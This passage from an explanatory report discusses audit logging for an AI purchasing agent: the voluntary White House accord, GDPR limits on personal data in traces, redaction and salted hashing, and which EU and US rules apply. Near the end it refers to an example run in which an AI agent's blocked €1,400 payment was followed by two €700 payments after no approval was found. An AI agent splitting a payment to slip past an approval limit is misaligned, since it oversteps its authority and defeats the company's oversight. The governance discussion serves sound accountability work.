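The White House Accord on Super Intelligence comes closer to an audit commitment. President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed it on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. Its usefulness as a source of evidence will depend on whether the auditors can choose which runs to examine and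 publish what they find.

### Keeping evidence without keeping too much personal data

Detailed traces are likely to contain personal data. The record of the purchasing run identifies the employee who set the task and would identify any manager who approved the payment. If the supplier is a sole trader, the bank account number is personal data too. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a company may collect only the personal data necessary for a stated purpose, and may keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires.

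The AI Act does not override these limits. The Omnibus restates that data protection law applies to personal data processed under the Act. The six-month retention rule applies unless data protection law provides otherwise.

A legal duty to log helps a company justify keeping personal data, because the GDPR permits processing that is necessary to meet a legal obligation. The same ground can allow the company to refuse a deletion request. If its agent is not high-risk, the company has no such duty under the AI Act. It then has more freedom to decide what to log, but a weaker justification for logging personal data, because it would usually have to rely on its legitimate interests and show that the interests of the people in the log do not override them.

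Several measures can reduce the conflict, each at some cost to the evidence.

| Measure | Example | Cost to an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Remove the manager's name before storage | Nobody can later establish who approved the payment |
| Separate storage | Log "manager 17" and keep the list of names elsewhere | An auditor needs both files |
| Limited access | Let risk staff see amounts but not names | Reviewers may need permission to follow up a finding |
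| Hash in place of content | Store a hash of the approval email | An auditor can check a copy of the email but cannot read it from the log |

Only redaction removes the name. The GDPR still treats coded data as personal if someone can reasonably link it to a person. An ordinary hash is also weak protection when there are few possible values. Anyone with a list of a company's 500 employees could hash each name and see which result matches the log. Adding a long random number to the name before hashing prevents this, as long as the number stays secret.

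Deletion creates a further problem, because removing an entry breaks a log's hash chain. The harness can avoid this in three steps:

1. It stores the manager's name and a random number in a separate file.
2. It calculates a hash of the two together and puts only this hash in the chained log.
3. When the retention period ends, the company deletes the name and the random number, including any backups.

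Until the deletion, an auditor can recalculate the hash to confirm the name. Afterwards, the auditor can still verify the chain, but nobody can feasibly recover the name from it. The company must set this up before the first run.

It is often best to record the fact a rule depends on instead of the person's identity. "Approved by someone authorised to spend up to €5,000" is enough to decide whether a €1,400 payment complied. An investigator who suspects a forged approval would still need the name, so the company could keep it separately for a shorter time. Prompts and emails are harder because personal details can appear anywhere in them and automatic redaction will miss some. A company could delete the full text early and keep amounts, times and decisions for longer, but it would then lose the context needed to judge compliance with rules that software can't check.

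### Which duties reach the purchasing agent?

Suppose the purchasing company operates in the EU and uses an agent designed only to pay invoices.

| Source of duty | Does it apply? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | No, because paying invoices is not a use in Annex III | The vendor markets the agent for recruitment as well |
| AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | No, for the same reason | The agent becomes high-risk; Article 73 would also need a serious incident |
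| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No, because the company only uses a model | The company develops a frontier model |
| White House accord | No, because the company did not sign it | The company makes a similar promise in a contract |
| GDPR | Yes, for personal data in the trace | The trace contains no personal data |
| Bookkeeping and tax law | Yes, for the invoice and the two payments | Retention periods differ between countries |

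If the company itself started using the agent to rank job applicants, it would change the agent's intended purpose. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a deployer who does this can take on the provider's obligations. The company would then have to make sure the agent met Article 12 as well as keep the logs.

For the invoice run as it happened, none of these laws specifically requires the company to record the blocked €1,400 call or the failed search for an approval. Bookkeeping law would require it to keep the invoice and records of the two €700 payments, but the company has to require the other evidence through its own policy. If it rents the agent, its contract with the hosting firm should also specify which events the firm logs, how long it keeps the logs and how soon it must hand them over.
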